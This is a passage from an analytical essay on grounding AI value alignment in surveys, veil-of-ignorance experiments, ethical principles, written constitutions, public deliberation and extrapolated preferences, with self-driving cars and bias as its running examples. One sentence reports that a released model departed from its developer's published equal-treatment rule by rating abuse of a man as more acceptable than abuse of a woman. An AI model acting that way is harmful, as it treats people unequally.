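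*Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes maximin to pessimism and a dislike of risk. Weidinger's team found little evidence of this. In their first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether people mentioned fairness explained 51%. But in the fifth study, which called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B", the veil had no significant effect. The other studies had described one option as helping the "most disadvantaged" players, so the veil's effect may depend partly on the wording.

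None of these experiments involved social status, but one involved age. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, described a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. Among participants over 60, 33% thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 62% of those who first imagined an even chance of being either patient, though that group had only 37 people. The exercise made little difference among participants under 30, with 66% finding it acceptable without the exercise and 62% with it.

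The veil therefore increased support for favouring the young. The researchers see this as removing a self-serving bias. The arithmetic supports this view, because someone behind the veil gains an average of 27.5 years if the younger patient is saved and 7.5 if the older one is. Someone who believes that everyone has an equal claim to go on living would say the exercise had replaced one bias with another.

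The same reasoning could bring back the preference for saving executives. The veil stops people from favouring themselves, but a selfish person behind it would still consider which life they would rather keep. Executives tend to live longer and more comfortably than homeless people, so Harsanyi's chooser might want the car to save the executive. A follower of Rawls could reply that the homeless person should be saved first because they are worse off. Leben's rule avoids the question by counting only chances of survival, a restriction Leben chose before applying the veil.

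### Principles that can overrule a preference

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, keep surveys but give them a smaller job. In their proposal, ethical principles decide which conditions an action must meet, and observation only establishes whether it meets them. Each action comes with the reasons for it, and the first principle is a test of whether those reasons could apply to everyone. If C stands for the reasons and A for the action, an agent must be able to believe rationally that all of this could be true together:

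everyone to whom C applies does A, and C still applies to the agent, and the agent does A

Suppose an ambulance uses its siren on every trip, even when there is no emergency, because the siren gets it there sooner. If all ambulances did this, drivers might start to ignore sirens, which would then no longer save time. Researchers can ask drivers whether they would ignore them. The answers are evidence of how drivers would react, but drivers' disapproval is not what makes the practice wrong.

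An action must also produce at least as much expected benefit as any other permissible action. Finally, it must not conflict with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. Kim and his co-authors apply this last test to a driver who can brake for a pedestrian at the risk of being hit from behind. Braking might harm nobody, while not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so the driver must brake whatever the public thinks.

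Kim and colleagues criticise the Moral Machine for not checking people's preferences before using them. If a culture valued an ethnic minority's lives less, a car trained on that culture's choices would do the same. Designers could respond that they left ethnicity out, but Kim and colleagues argue that this is itself an ethical choice. The result no longer describes the culture accurately, and nobody has examined the preferences that remain.

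The three tests may not rule out a preference for executives. Every car could favour them without defeating the reason for doing so, which is not true of the sirens. When a crash is unavoidable, either choice wrecks somebody's plans. The benefit test depends on whether an executive's survival does others more good, and a defender of the preference would say it does. Kim and colleagues allow that their principles may not be sufficient for ethical conduct, so a developer could add one that requires equal treatment. The protection against discrimination would then come entirely from that extra principle, which someone would have to choose.

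Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained a principle into a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. The examples showed a player maximising

value = (1 − κ) × own payoff, given how others are likely to play + κ × own payoff if everyone played the same way

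A player with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while κ is 0.5 in the "moral" model. The second term is based on Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. It also includes a small veil of ignorance, because each player is equally likely to move first or second.

The training also affected responses to dilemmas about cars. When asked how willing it would be to buy a car that sacrifices its passengers to save 20 pedestrians, the moral model gave a rating of 66 out of 100 with a relative on board and 67 with a colleague. A model trained to be selfish gave ratings of 20 with a relative and 88 with a colleague. These dilemmas involve a choice between passengers and pedestrians, so they don't show how the model would treat people of different status.

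The researchers also used BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Their fine-tuned model correctly answered "unknown" to 97% of the questions that lacked enough information and answered 97% of the rest correctly, the best results in the comparison. When it guessed, it chose the answer that went against the stereotype 57% of the time. It is surprising that training on a game about betrayal would help with this. The training examples also taught the model to reason step by step before answering, which might explain the improvement just as well as the moral formula does.

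### Written principles for language models

Developers can also state their principles in ordinary language. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles. The model then judged which of two answers followed a principle better, and these judgements replaced human ratings of harmfulness in its preference training. This removes one way for raters' prejudices to enter the training, although the model's judgements may also be prejudiced.

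Anthropic wrote the first list of principles itself. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on each other's. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and included a principle about accommodating people with disabilities. A model trained on it had lower bias scores in all nine social categories of the BBQ benchmark than one trained on Anthropic's list, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

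This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between two models from 2023, and it is unclear which principles made the difference. The researchers also influenced the public's list considerably. They removed statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or unworkable, merged similar ones, and reworded the rest for training. Statements that split the participants, such as whether the common good should come before individual liberty, did not make the list, so a constitution drafted this way gives less guidance on questions that divide people.

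Company principles published since then endorse equal treatment in general terms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to treat similar people similarly and not to discriminate by protected traits unless the law or the context justifies it, as with help for disabled people. Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) includes fairness and the safety of vulnerable groups among the values its models should weigh, and forbids them to help a business discriminate illegally against its users.

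American federal law does not generally protect people from discrimination for being homeless, so a model could follow a ban on illegal discrimination and still favour executives over homeless people. A written principle also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. GPT-5.5 was released after OpenAI published its rule, yet it rated abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse as far more acceptable than abusing a woman for the same purpose.

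### Deliberation by the people affected

Surveys and online votes collect opinions that people may have formed in seconds, while deliberation gives a smaller group time, information and a chance to argue. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe a system for the food charity 412 Food Rescue whose voters also designed it. The voters discussed which features should count, then each built a personal model by comparing options or writing out a rule. They could inspect the model before letting it vote for them.

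The finished system's recommendations favoured recipients in poorer areas more than the staff's past decisions had. Building it also exposed inconsistencies in those decisions. These results are good evidence that ordinary people can design a workable rule, though participants did much of the work individually, so the project tested participation more than debate. The people who ate the food were represented only by the organisations that fed them.

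Health care offers a purer case of deliberation. In 2003, the British health body NICE asked its Citizens Council, 30 members of the public, whether a patient's age should affect which treatments the health service pays for. After hearing from experts and debating, most members concluded that health should not be valued more highly at some ages than at others. They accepted using age where it indicates a patient's likely benefit or risk.

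This is nearly the opposite of the veil's effect on the over-60s in the ventilator study. One question concerned national policy and the other a single machine, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that a government could get the answer it wanted on age by choosing how to consult people.

Deliberation can also go wrong. Organisers pick the experts and write the briefing papers, and confident, educated members may dominate the discussion. Seattle's dialysis committee, a small group of mostly lay people, deliberated at length and still judged patients by income and church work. It met in private, decided case by case, and had no patients among its members. A panel that set general rules in public and included affected people would find it harder to judge patients that way, but a majority could still outvote the affected members.

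### What people would want after reflection

Some researchers would base AI decisions on the preferences people would have if they had thought harder. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Some of the kidney interviewees worried about their own bias towards parents, and a rule based on their considered views would leave that bias out. But nobody can observe these views, so developers have to predict them and could mistake their own opinions for the conclusions everyone would reach.

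*ProgressGym* (2024), by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, offers a way to test such predictions against history. The team collected texts from the 13th century to the 21st and trained 18 language models on them, each on the writing of a single century. These models stand in for people of different periods. An alignment method then has to keep up with their changing values, predict the next change, or cope with the AI's own influence on them. The simplest forecast continues the current trend:

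next value = current value + (current value − previous value)

If support for favouring executives fell from 70% to 60% over one period, a developer using this formula would train the system as if support were 50%. The aim is to avoid building today's prejudices permanently into a machine, as many people in earlier centuries would have done with their acceptance of slavery.

A trend is not always progress, however. Americans' reported bias against fat people fell for years but rose after 2021, and a system that extrapolated from that rise would become more biased than the public. To prevent this, a developer must decide which changes are improvements and which are lapses, because the data don't include that judgment. The texts are also skewed, because in the early centuries few people could write, and those who could were rarely poor.

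Individuals' changes of mind are also hard to label, because researchers could not always tell from the repeated kidney surveys whether people's answers changed through reflection or tiredness. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a later paper from a team also led by Qiu, examines the AI's own influence on people's values.

### Who decides what counts as a prejudice

Each of these methods requires someone to decide what counts as a correct preference. Leben chose to count survival and ignore length of life. Lu's team set κ to 0.5, and Anthropic's researchers decided which public statements were unworkable. The people making these choices tend to be educated and well paid, and few have been homeless. Weidinger and her co-authors say developers should not simply encode values they happen to hold, but a correction that nobody outside the company agreed to would do that.

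One reply, which is right, is that leaving preferences uncorrected is also a choice. A developer who trains a car on people's answers to forced-choice questions has decided that those answers count for more than the same public's wish for equal treatment. Developers therefore cannot avoid making judgements, but this does not entitle them to make whichever ones they like.

A better reply, at least for gender and status, is that the public has already identified these preferences as prejudice. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore both, so a developer who removes those weights is following people's stated principles rather than the choices they clicked. This reply fails for age, on which the public is divided, and it would fail for any prejudice that people openly endorse. In those cases, the argument for overruling the public has to rest on the rights of the people harmed,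 which courts and parliaments have a better claim than engineers to define.

Weidinger and colleagues also point out that the public can examine principles more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. Publishing a principle such as "ignore social status" doesn't make it legitimate, but it lets anyone read it and object. Few people could find the same policy, or its opposite, among 40 million clicks.

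Deliberation depends least on designers' judgement, because participants can reject the question they are given. A panel can ask why the car needs to know anyone's occupation, call another expert, or refuse to rank people at all. People behind a veil of ignorance can only choose between the options on the screen, and someone else decides what they might lose. Forecasting moral change seems to depend on designers most, since they must judge which changes are progress before anyone else can check. Deliberation keeps its advantage only if someone other than the developer selects the panel and the developer is bound by its decisions.
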